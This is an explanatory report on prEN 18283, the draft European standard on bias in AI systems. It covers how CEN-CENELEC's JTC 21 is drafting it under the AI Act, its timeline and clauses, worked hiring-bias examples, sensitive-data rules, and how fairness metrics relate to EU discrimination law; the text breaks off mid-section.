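# prEN 18283, the draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems

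## What the standard is for and how Working Group 3 writes it

prEN 18283 is a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. Bias, in this field, means that a system treats some people or groups systematically differently from others: a program that ranks job applications, say, and gives women lower scores than men with the same record. The draft sets out how a company that develops an AI system should look for such differences, measure them and reduce them. The letters "prEN" mark a European Standard that is still a draft. On adoption the "pr" drops away and the document becomes EN 18283.

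CEN and CENELEC are producing prEN 18283 through JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. They are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees. JTC 21's Working Group 3 (WG 3), "Engineering aspects", is drafting the standard. The work responds to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 10 of the Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them and place them on the market, to examine their data for bias and deal with what they find. High-risk systems are those in the Act's regulated categories. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives software that sorts CVs and systems that score people's credit as examples.

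### How a harmonised standard works

Legislators wrote Article 10 of the AI Act in general terms, without specifying which groups a provider should compare, which statistic it should use or how large a gap between groups it may leave. EU product law has long set essential requirements in legislation and left technical detail to standards. In a draft of its request for standards on high-risk systems, the European Commission described the AI Act as following this approach.

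A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission sent its request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act was published. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the later history. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission amended the request (as M/613) and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the two bodies also missed.

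The Commission asked for specifications on the quality of the datasets that providers use to train, validate and test their systems. It also asked for specifications on how providers manage data, including how they detect and address biases and the potential for "proxy discrimination". A proxy is a neutral-looking piece of information that stands in for a protected characteristic. A lender's model that has no data on applicants' ethnic origin can still penalise people of one origin through their postcodes, if they live mostly in certain districts. By naming proxies, the Commission recognised that a dataset can produce ethnic bias even if it has no column for ethnicity.

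CEN and CENELEC then draft the text, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and the law, and national members vote on it. The standard has legal effect only once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Article 40 of the Act then gives high-risk systems that conform to the standard a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume they meet the matching requirements of the Act. In its amended request, the Commission specified that the presumption concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and extends only as far as the standard, or the cited part of it, covers them.

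If the Commission cites the future EN 18283, a provider that follows the standard for its CV-sorting program would be presumed to meet the bias provisions of Article 10. The provider would still have to show by other means that people can oversee the program, because human oversight is a separate requirement. The presumption also would not protect the provider under discrimination law, which lies outside the AI Act.

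The standard is voluntary. A provider can use its own method of finding and treating bias, but it must still comply with Article 10. It then has to justify that method from scratch to its own lawyers, and perhaps later to an authority, which may cost more than following the standard, especially for a small company. The standard is therefore likely to become the usual practice, so its details matter even to people who will never read it. Even if a provider follows the standard, an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence that the system falls short of the law.

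### WG 3 and its neighbours

James Davenport convenes WG 3, which means that he chairs its meetings and steers the drafts towards agreement. (StandICT.eu, a European project that supports experts in standards work, lists Patrick Bezombes of France as "convenor" on StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, but does not name the group he convenes.)

Most experts join WG 3 through their national standards body. Each body runs a national committee that follows the European work, and it nominates experts from that committee. In Germany the body is DIN, and its committee for this draft is a working group called "Data". An engineer at a German software company would join that committee, and DIN could then send her to WG 3, where she would speak as an individual expert. Countries take positions later, when the national bodies vote, and the national committees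 work out how each body should vote.

JTC 21 has spread the AI Act's requirements over several working groups. The February 2026 issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) has the fullest public account of who does what. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which provides the secretariat for the newsletter; a JTC 21 task group reviews the contents.) The main drafts were these:

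| Working group | Draft | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| WG 2, Operational aspects | prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| | prEN 18286 | Quality management |
| WG 3, Engineering aspects | prEN 18283 | Bias |
| | prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets |
| | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events |
| WG 4, Foundational and societal aspects | prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
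| | prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness |

WG 1 advises on strategy and has described how all these standards fit together in a technical report, a type of document that only provides information. WG 5 handles cybersecurity. WG 3 also has two projects on natural language processing. One gives an overview of the tasks that such systems perform, and the other covers how to evaluate them.

These subjects overlap more than the table shows. WG 2's risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. WG 3's own dataset draft defines measures of representativeness, and unrepresentative data is among the most common causes of bias. A provider of a hiring tool would therefore encounter the same problem in at least three standards, as a risk to identify, as a property of its data, and as a difference in how the finished system treats people. Only prEN 18283 focuses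 mainly on the last of these. It covers bias from the design of the algorithm as well as from data.

### From work item to enquiry draft

Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias* points out that before this project, the standards documents on bias were technical reports or technical specifications, which have less force than a full standard. The European project to write a full standard, work item JT021036, began on 21 August 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page. DIN opened its own German project that November. An outline of the text followed in June 2025.

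Outsiders know little about what happened inside the group after that, because JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential while it works on them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Some dated evidence of the group's work is public.

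In early January 2026, experts reviewed prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 at a three-day workshop in Delft, with some joining online. In February, ETUC reported that WG 3 was still adjusting both texts and aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June. In March, JTC 21 circulated a working draft of the bias standard for five weeks of comments. ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigating bias during that period, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a news item from about June 2026. It is not publicly known whether WG 3 met its June target.

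A draft was on sale by 13 November 2026. DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an English version of prEN 18283:2026 with the date "2026-11". National bodies issue a draft in this form for the public enquiry, when anyone can comment through their national body and the national members vote. DIN gives no dates for the enquiry, and the month it lists is only an edition label. DIN labelled its copy of the quality management draft "2025-12", but the title page of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the date of issue as 7 November 2025, about a week after that enquiry had opened.

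If DIN worked at the same pace this time, the enquiry on prEN 18283 opened in October or early November 2026. If it also lasts twelve weeks, as the quality management enquiry did, it will end between the turn of the year and early February 2027. These dates are estimates, and no vote result had appeared by early December 2026.

### The shortcut of October 2025

A European standard normally goes through two votes. The first, called the enquiry, also collects comments. The drafters then work through the comments and send the revised text to the national members for a Formal Vote, a yes or no on the final wording.

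In the autumn of 2025, after both of the Commission's deadlines had passed, the Technical Board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work changed the procedure for the AI standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) for November describes the changes. On 30 September the board paused the registration of new project proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards have been through enquiry. In mid-October it allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish an AI standard directly, without a Formal Vote, if the enquiry vote is positive. It also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active to finish delayed texts.

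Commission officials backed the measures. According to the December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. They also confirmed that the Commission would assess, before each requested standard went to enquiry, whether it could later cite the text in the Official Journal. There is a good case for checking early, because an objection after two years of drafting and a successful vote would waste a lot of work.

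Because of the shortcut, the enquiry may be the last time a country can vote on the bias standard. If the vote is positive and the drafters then rewrite a disputed clause in response to a comment, CEN and CENELEC can publish the new wording without another vote. Under the old procedure, every national body could accept or reject it first. A national body that likes most of the draft but objects to one part therefore has more reason than before to vote no at the enquiry.

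### What an enquiry can change

The quality management standard, prEN 18286, covers the internal procedures that a provider needs under Article 17 of the AI Act. It is the only one of the AI Act drafts to have completed the whole process, which it did after first being rejected. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

The draft prEN 18286 failed its enquiry, which is a weighted vote under CEN rules. ETUC reports that it missed both required thresholds, for the number of national members in favour and for the share of population they represent. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and experts met in London for five days in early March to debate the answers that someone wanted reconsidered.

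Because the vote had been negative, the revised text could not skip the Formal Vote. The members approved it in that vote, which ended on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286:2026 to 12 July, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. As of that month, it was the only harmonised standard under the AI Act to have been cited there.

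After the failed enquiry, the quality management standard needed a second vote but was not abandoned. Enough countries could accept the final text once they had seen how the editor dealt with their objections. This is fairly encouraging for anyone unhappy with the draft on bias, because comments at this stage have real influence. The bias standard may not go as smoothly, though. Standards bodies have been writing quality management standards for decades, whereas people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment.

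### When the obligations apply

Under the original Act, most obligations for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026 and which entered into force on 27 July. The reasons given in recital 40 include the delayed availability of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

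The new date depends on why a system is high-risk. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. Most of the systems that people worry are biased belong to the first group.

There is also a grace period. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations until its design changes significantly. A CV-sorting program that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 10 until its provider makes such a change.

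The schedule is tight for providers who launch later. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. The draft on bias was on sale by 13 November 2026. If it takes as long from that date, it will be cited at the end of October 2027, about five weeks before the obligations for hiring and credit scoring begin. A positive vote at the enquiry would let CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote and save some months. If the vote fails and the comments take longer to settle than they did for EN 18286, providers will have to comply with Article 10 before there is a cited standard to follow.

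## How the draft defines bias and what it requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Paragraph 2(f) requires providers to examine this data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find.

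Paragraph 2(f) emphasizes feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If an employer hires only the applicants whom a program recommends, it never learns how the others would have performed. The next version of the program then trains on performance data from only the applicants who were hired.

Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must also suit the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. A provider may combine several datasets to meet these criteria. If a system involves no training, as with a program that follows hand-written rules, only the test data has to meet them.

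Representative data can still be biased. An employer's archive of applications may match the pool of applicants perfectly and still record the decisions of managers who preferred men. CEN and CENELEC are handling representativeness and bias mostly in separate drafts. The dataset draft, prEN 18284, has a scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, that covers ways to assess representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which is close to the wording of paragraph 3. prEN 18283 covers most of the duties to find and treat bias.

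In slides dated 27 June 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) outlined both drafts as they stood on 25 June. The dataset draft had separate headings for "debiasing" data and for debiasing annotations, the labels that people attach to data. Both headings referred readers to the bias draft.

### The ISO/IEC documents that came before

Neither Article 10 nor the published scope of prEN 18283 defines bias. The drafters most likely started from the vocabulary of ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies. That vocabulary defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others (Smith, 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*).

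This definition is neutral. A program that ranks applicants for a lorry-driving job should treat people with a lorry licence differently from people without one, and that difference also counts as bias. ISO and IEC therefore use a second term, "unwanted bias", for bias that an organisation should deal with.

The two bodies set out this vocabulary in TR 24027, a technical report from 2021. CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). It sorts the sources of unwanted bias into three groups:

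- **Human cognitive biases** are errors in how people think. They include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, and confirmation bias.
- **Data bias** includes unrepresentative samples, missing information and problems with labels.
- **Engineering decisions** include the choice of algorithm and of the features, or pieces of information, that a model uses.

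Smith counts 23 types of bias in the report, which also names four metrics for comparing groups. Demographic parity compares how often a system gives each group a favourable result. Equalized odds, equality of opportunity and predictive equality compare how often the system is right or wrong about members of each group.

The last part of the report covers optional ways to treat bias, arranged by stage of a system's life. At the outset, for example, a developer can consult experts from other disciplines, identify the people the system will affect, document its data sources and decide what results would be acceptable.

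ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is more demanding. ISO and IEC prepared it with JTC 21. It covers only machine learning systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers. These include most programs for hiring and credit scoring. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which use the word "shall".

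Many of these requirements concern preparation. An organisation must identify the people with a stake in the system and document the conditions under which it will evaluate the system for bias. For speech recognition, those conditions might include both native and non-native speakers. Test data must be representative, and so must training data unless the algorithm is specifically designed to cope with unrepresentative data. The organisation must also consider groups at risk even if the data does not identify their members, since doing so can reveal proxies for group membership.

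Before it evaluates a system, the organisation must decide how much error it will tolerate and justify that choice. Any criterion for the system's outputs must be a number, such as a maximum rate of false positives. If the system is more often correct for one group than for another, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The clause that requires this sets no maximum difference, so an organisation could satisfy it by reporting and explaining a large gap, although it must separately assess and treat the risks of bias that it has identified.

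TS 12791 also allows an organisation to accept a bias that it has observed and mitigated, if it considers the remaining bias appropriate for the use in question. The specification mentions legal requirements only as one possible source of an organisation's bias requirements, alongside customer expectations and the organisation's own goals and policies.

Soon after the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* why documents like these would not be enough. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which rules out TR 24027. The JRC also objected that international AI standards, even those with requirements, tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. For example, a bank may regard a biased credit model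 as a risk to its reputation, but an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects is harmed even if nobody hears about it.

The JRC expected the European standards on data to start from risks to people. It also wanted explicit criteria for choosing metrics and rules on the evidence a provider needs to defend its choice.

| | TR 24027:2021 | TS 12791:2024 | prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Information only | Voluntary requirements, with no presumption of conformity | None as a draft; a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the adopted standard |
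| **Scope** | Bias in AI systems, especially those that help people make decisions | Machine learning for classification and regression | Bias in AI systems, from data or from algorithms (published scope, 2026) |
| **Requirements** | None | Mostly on process, documentation and testing | Management requirements and specifications for reducing bias (outline, June 2025) |
| **Link to EU law** | None specific | Legal requirements of any country are one possible source | Supports Article 10 of the AI Act |

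### The clauses of the June 2025 outline

Davenport's slides are the best free guide to the clauses of prEN 18283. The 2026 draft is for sale, and its project page, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), gives the scope but no table of contents. WG 3 worked on the text for more than a year after Davenport's outline, so the clauses may have changed.

In the version of 25 June 2025, clause 6 described how bias appears in AI systems and datasets, and clause 7 gave examples. Clause 8 set the requirements for managing bias. Davenport noted that it interacted with the standards on risk management and quality management, which makes sense because a provider needs someone responsible for bias and a place to record what they find.

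Clause 9 covered assessment. It included a process for assessing bias in datasets and a subclause on measures of bias, which are arguably the most contentious part of the document. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to that subclause, as the group was still looking for people to help write it two months before CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards.

Clauses 10 and 11 both dealt with treatment. Clause 10 specified methods to reduce bias, and clause 11 specified methods to reduce its impact. Each had one part on raw data and another on annotations. The outline does not explain how the clauses differ, but their titles suggest that a provider would use clause 10 to correct the data and clause 11 to limit the damage from flaws that remain.

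To see how the clauses might work together, suppose a provider wants to train a CV-sorting program on 10,000 past applications, 7,000 from men and 3,000 from women. A recruiter has marked each one "suitable" or "unsuitable". The provider first uses the dataset standard to check whether the applications represent the people who apply for such jobs, and finds that they do.

The provider's engineers then use clauses 6 and 7 of the bias standard to list the forms that bias could take here. The recruiters may have been prejudiced, for instance, and a column for gaps in employment may be a proxy for motherhood. Under clause 8, the provider puts someone in charge, decides which groups to compare and records the risk of sex discrimination in its risk management file.

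For the assessment in clause 9, the provider compares the ratings and finds that recruiters marked 40% of the men suitable (2,800 people) but only 25% of the women (750). This gap alone does not prove that the recruiters were unfair, because the men may have had more relevant experience. So the provider asks other recruiters to rate a random sample of the applications, with names and other signs of sex removed. These recruiters mark 36% of the men and 32% of the women suitable, so most of the original gap seems to come from the ratings rather than from the applications.

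The obvious remedy under clause 10 is to replace the annotations by having recruiters rate all 10,000 applications blind. The raw data may also need correcting, for example if some employers' records list parental leave as unemployment.

If new ratings cost too much, the provider could keep the old ones and reduce their impact under clause 11. One way is to give some applications more weight in training. The recruiters marked 35.5% of all applicants suitable. At that rate, 1,065 women would be suitable instead of 750, so the provider counts each of the 750 as 1.42 applications (1,065 ÷ 750). It counts each suitable man as 0.89 and adjusts the weights of the unsuitable applicants to match. The share of suitable ratings is then the same for men and women in the weighted data. But the blind ratings still showed a gap of four percentage points, so the provider would have to justify treating the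 two groups as equally suitable. It would also have to test the finished program, since a model can pick up the bias again through proxies.

How much the standard helps with such choices in practice will depend on its examples and on how detailed its methods are. Adrian Byrne of CeADAR, an applied AI centre in Ireland, has worked on this for WG 3 with a fellowship from StandICT.eu. His *Contribution to “Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems”* describes an example, with requirements, of finding and mitigating bias in tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the applications above). He aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized companies and saw a "current lack of detail" on the subject. It is not publicly known how much of his text is in the 2026 draft. ETUC's proposal for more guidance on mitigation suggests that it saw a similar gap.

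Groups are easier to compare when the data is in a table. If a dataset has columns for sex and rating, for example, comparing the ratings of men and women is fairly simple. A provider whose system analyses free text or video interviews first has to work out what to count.

Davenport's outline also has less on algorithms than one would expect from the published scope, which includes bias from "algorithm design choices". The subclauses he listed on treating bias all concern raw data or annotations. This may only be because his talk was about the data provisions of Article 10. But if the 2026 draft has the same emphasis, it will be of limited use to a provider whose data is sound but whose model performs worse for a small group because its designers optimised for average accuracy.

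### Unwanted by whom?

According to DIN's page, the draft covers the assessment and treatment of bias in AI systems. This includes, "in the context of the AI Act", biases "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A specification is a company's document setting out what its system should do.

This wording could exclude discrimination that the provider and its customer both accept. Suppose the provider of the CV-sorting program writes in its specification that the program may recommend women 15 percentage points less often than men, because that matches past hiring, and the employer who buys the program agrees. Under that specification, the gap is not unwanted. Yet it may well be discrimination that EU law prohibits, and the women the program rejects had no say in the specification. Because of the "and" in the scope, the wording read literally covers only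 bias that both companies reject, so a provider could argue that a gap is out of scope merely because the customer was happy with it.

One good reply is that, according to the scope, the standard's subject "includes" bias of this kind, so the standard is not limited to what companies dislike. Another is that the words "in the context of the AI Act" invoke the legal test in Article 10(2)(f). A provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, whatever its specification allows, and it cannot make a disparity lawful by listing it as acceptable there.

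These replies seem legally right, but the wording could still cause trouble in practice, because engineers will probably use the standard more often than they read the Act. An engineer who starts from the company's specification may never ask whether it is lawful. The requirements in the body of the standard matter more here than the scope. A clause requiring providers to check every tolerated difference against Article 10(2)(f) would largely remove the problem. Davenport's outline is too brief to show whether the draft included one.

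Some reference to a system's purpose is still necessary, because many differences in treatment are justified. For example, a program that helps doctors choose the dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys may systematically recommend lower doses for patients over 75, because kidney function tends to decline with age. This is bias in the ISO/IEC sense, but removing it could poison people. The provider should describe the difference, and the medical evidence for it, in its specification.

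In both cases the company has specified a difference between groups. The lower dose is acceptable because there is medical evidence that it protects older patients, and that evidence would be just as good if the provider had never mentioned it. The only reason for the hiring gap is that employers used to hire that way. Specifying a difference therefore does not justify it, though the specification is a useful record of the justification. The dosing program could still have an unwanted bias between the same age groups if, for example, its developers had so little data on patients over 75 that its recommendations for them were often wrong.

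Internet Policy Review reports that some commentators see a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such moral and political questions themselves, but if they seek consensus among groups with opposing interests, they may never reach it. Drafters might therefore prefer to refer to each company's specification, which avoids both difficulties but leaves the hardest question to the party with the most to gain from a lenient answer.

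Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, has published its own specification, which openly lets readers decide which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral, taking into account the law as well as their own values and ideas of fairness. That is reasonable for a document meant to raise awareness among a wide audience, but it would be a poor basis for a presumption that a system complies with the law.

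### Sensitive data and the former Article 10(5)

To find out whether a program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider usually needs to know which people in its data belong to that minority. EU data protection law allows organisations to process this information only on limited grounds, because ethnic origin is one of its "special categories" of personal data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the provider in the hiring example could compare men with women under the ordinary rules.

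Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for this purpose. Providers of high-risk systems could process special categories of data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if they met six conditions. They had to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit the reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
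- control and document who had access to it;
- keep it from other parties;
- delete it once they had corrected the bias, or at the end of its retention period if that came sooner;
- record why they had needed it.

Some of these conditions cause practical problems. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check the next version of its system. The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor. Guidance would be valuable, but Davenport's slides mark the paragraph as "not being standardised currently".

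Davenport's first reason was that the paragraph is a conditional permission, so it contains nothing that every provider must do. His second was that the committee had little earlier work to build on and lacked specific knowledge of the subject. He asked how one could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". Such phrases call for legal judgments that depend on the case, and a court may interpret them differently from a committee of engineers. He again invited help.

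In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the European Union moved the contents of Article 10(5) into a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. It also extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to look for bias. According to Recital 9, harmful bias can also result from what deployers do, or arise in systems outside the high-risk categories, such as software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. The legislators also wanted the permission to be available before the high-risk obligations begin, so that providers can prepare.

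Under the same strict conditions, an employer that uses the CV-sorting program could now check whether the program disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin. Previously the exception covered only the program's provider, which may never see how the program performs on that employer's applicants.

The move does not make the subject easier to standardise. Article 4a is still a permission, and "strictly necessary" is no clearer than before. Article 4a also lies outside Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements the Commission asked the standards to cover, although the amended Article 10(1) refers back to it. DIN's published scope for the 2026 draft does not mention sensitive data. If the draft has no guidance on such data, a provider could follow its process for measuring bias and still need a data protection lawyer to determine whether it may collect the data the process depends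 on.

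## Fairness metrics and EU discrimination law

A provider that knows the sex or ethnic origin of the people in its data still has to choose how to measure fairness. It could compare how many people its program selects from each group, or how often the program is wrong about people in each group. The same program can look fair on one comparison and unfair on the other.

A fairness metric is a formula for such a comparison. Researchers have developed hundreds of them, according to Mittelstadt's guide *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024). The guide is for equality bodies, the public bodies that deal with discrimination in each country. Their European network, Equinet, commissioned it.

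### Four common metrics

Take a program that selects job applicants. In each group it selects some qualified people (true positives, TP) and some unqualified people (false positives, FP). It also rejects some qualified people (false negatives, FN) and some unqualified people (true negatives, TN). Four of the best-known metrics use only these counts:

| Metric | What has to be equal across groups | Formula | Suitable use, according to Mittelstadt |
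|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Hiring, loans |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected (true positive rate, TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Cancer screening |
| Equalized odds | TPR, and also the share of unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate, FPR) | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | Deciding on risky surgery |
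| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified (positive predictive value, PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Police identification of suspects |

(Predictive parity is different from predictive equality, one of the metrics in TR 24027, which compares false positive rates.)

Mittelstadt chooses a metric for each use mainly by asking which error does the most harm. In cancer screening, the worst error is usually missing a cancer, so the system should find the same share of real cases in every group. The choice is harder in hiring, because past decisions may be prejudiced and people disagree about who was qualified. Mittelstadt recommends demographic parity for such cases because it can be calculated without knowing who was qualified.

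In the CV-sorting example, recruiters had marked 40% of the men and 25% of the women suitable, and blind ratings suggested that most of this gap was unfair. A program that copied the recruiters' ratings exactly would make no errors when measured against them, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity while reproducing the whole gap. Measuring demographic parity would reveal the gap, but not how much of it came from prejudice and how much from differences in experience.

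### Why the metrics conflict

Even if everyone agrees on who is qualified, a program usually cannot satisfy all four metrics. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and the program selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
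| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 16 |
| Total selected | 50 | 32 |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The program satisfies equalized odds and equality of opportunity, but it fails demographic parity because it selects people from B at only 0.64 times the rate for A. It also fails predictive parity. An employer who noticed that half of the people selected from B could not do the job might start to distrust all applicants from B, including the qualified ones.

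The provider could achieve demographic parity by selecting 18 more people from B. Only four qualified people in B remain unselected, so at least 14 of the 18 would be unqualified. At best, the program would then select all of B's qualified applicants and 37.5% of its unqualified ones, compared with 80% and 20% in A. This would violate equalized odds. Alternatively, the provider could select 18 fewer people from A, but at least eight of the 18 people no longer selected would be qualified, and nobody in B would benefit.

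The conflict is general. If p is the share of qualified people in a group, then

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all applicants who are both qualified and selected, and the bottom is the share of all applicants selected. Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives the number of qualified people selected for each unqualified one:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × (p / (1 − p)).

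Under equalized odds, TPR/FPR is the same in both groups, here 0.8/0.2, or 4. The ratio of qualified to unqualified people, p/(1 − p), is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the program selects four qualified people for each unqualified one in A, and one for each in B, which gives the 80% and 50% in the table. If p differs between the groups, equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold only if the program selects no unqualified people or no qualified people.

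Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The share of applicants selected is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their shares can match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the program no better than random selection. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) credits the discovery that fairness metrics can be incompatible to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017).

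Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, because even a program that made no errors would select 50 people from A and 20 from B. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a given use.

### What EU law counts as discrimination

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, and does not define discrimination with any of these formulas. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student working paper, takes its definitions of the two types from the EU's directive on racial equality.

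Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. It does not require intent. A program that deducted points from applicants of a certain ethnic origin would be a clear case.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are proportionate, meaning appropriate and necessary. Mittelstadt expects most discrimination by AI systems to be indirect, because developers often remove protected characteristics from the data while proxies remain.

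In the example, a rejected applicant from group B could point out that the program selected 50% of A and only 32% of B. The employer could reply that it needs qualified staff, which is a legitimate aim. It would also have to show that the program is a good way to find them, which is difficult when half of the people it selects from B are unqualified. If a short work test would find qualified people just as well with less disadvantage to B, the program is not necessary. Whether the ratio of 0.64 is lawful could therefore depend on whether the employer had a better method available.

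This is the main reason courts judge case by case. A fire service's strength test may be justified even though it excludes many women, if firefighters need that strength. A program that marks applicants down for career breaks may create a much smaller gap and still be unlawful, if the breaks don't predict how well people work. A numerical limit on the gap could give the wrong result in both cases. Meding adds that fundamental rights often have to be balanced against each other and can't be quantified.

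The EU's Court of Justice set out its preferred way to compare groups in *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about a British rule that required two years' employment. It recommended comparing the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. But it has not set a general figure for how large a difference must be. Mittelstadt collects the phrases it has used instead, such as "considerably more" and "far more", and concludes that translating them into thresholds is difficult if not impossible. US federal agencies, by contrast, adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact.

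The result also depends on how a provider defines the groups. Suppose a program selects 60% of white women, 40% of Black women, 40% of white men and 60% of Black men, with 100 applicants in each group. The selection rate is then 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. A provider that tested sex and ethnic origin separately would find no difference, although the program selects Black women much less often than white women. According to Meding, it is still unclear how far the Court of Justice recognises such intersectional discrimination as a separate form of discrimination.

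### Who can prove it?

A person who claims discrimination must first establish facts that suggest it occurred. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which can dispute the facts or justify the rule. Statistics can be enough for the first step in an indirect discrimination case, although Mittelstadt warns that courts do not always admit them.

Getting the statistics is harder. A rejected applicant sees one decision and usually doesn't know how the program treated anyone else. Deman adds that the system may be too complex to explain, that companies treat the technical details as confidential, and that few claimants can afford the expertise needed to analyse them. The AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but Deman doubts that this right covers this kind of evidence.

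Equality bodies are in a better position to get evidence. Under Article 77 of the Act, authorities that a country has designated to protect fundamental rights can demand a provider's documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask for the system to be tested. What they find will depend partly on what the standards lead providers to measure and record. A bias standard could therefore affect discrimination cases even though it has no authority to decide them. For example, if it requires providers to record selection rates for each group, an equality body may have the figures it needs to start a case.

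### Where the AI Act refers to metrics and where to law

Meding examined the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems article by article. Two of these rules relate mainly to discrimination law. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, which include the right to non-discrimination. Article 10(2)(f) refers directly to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

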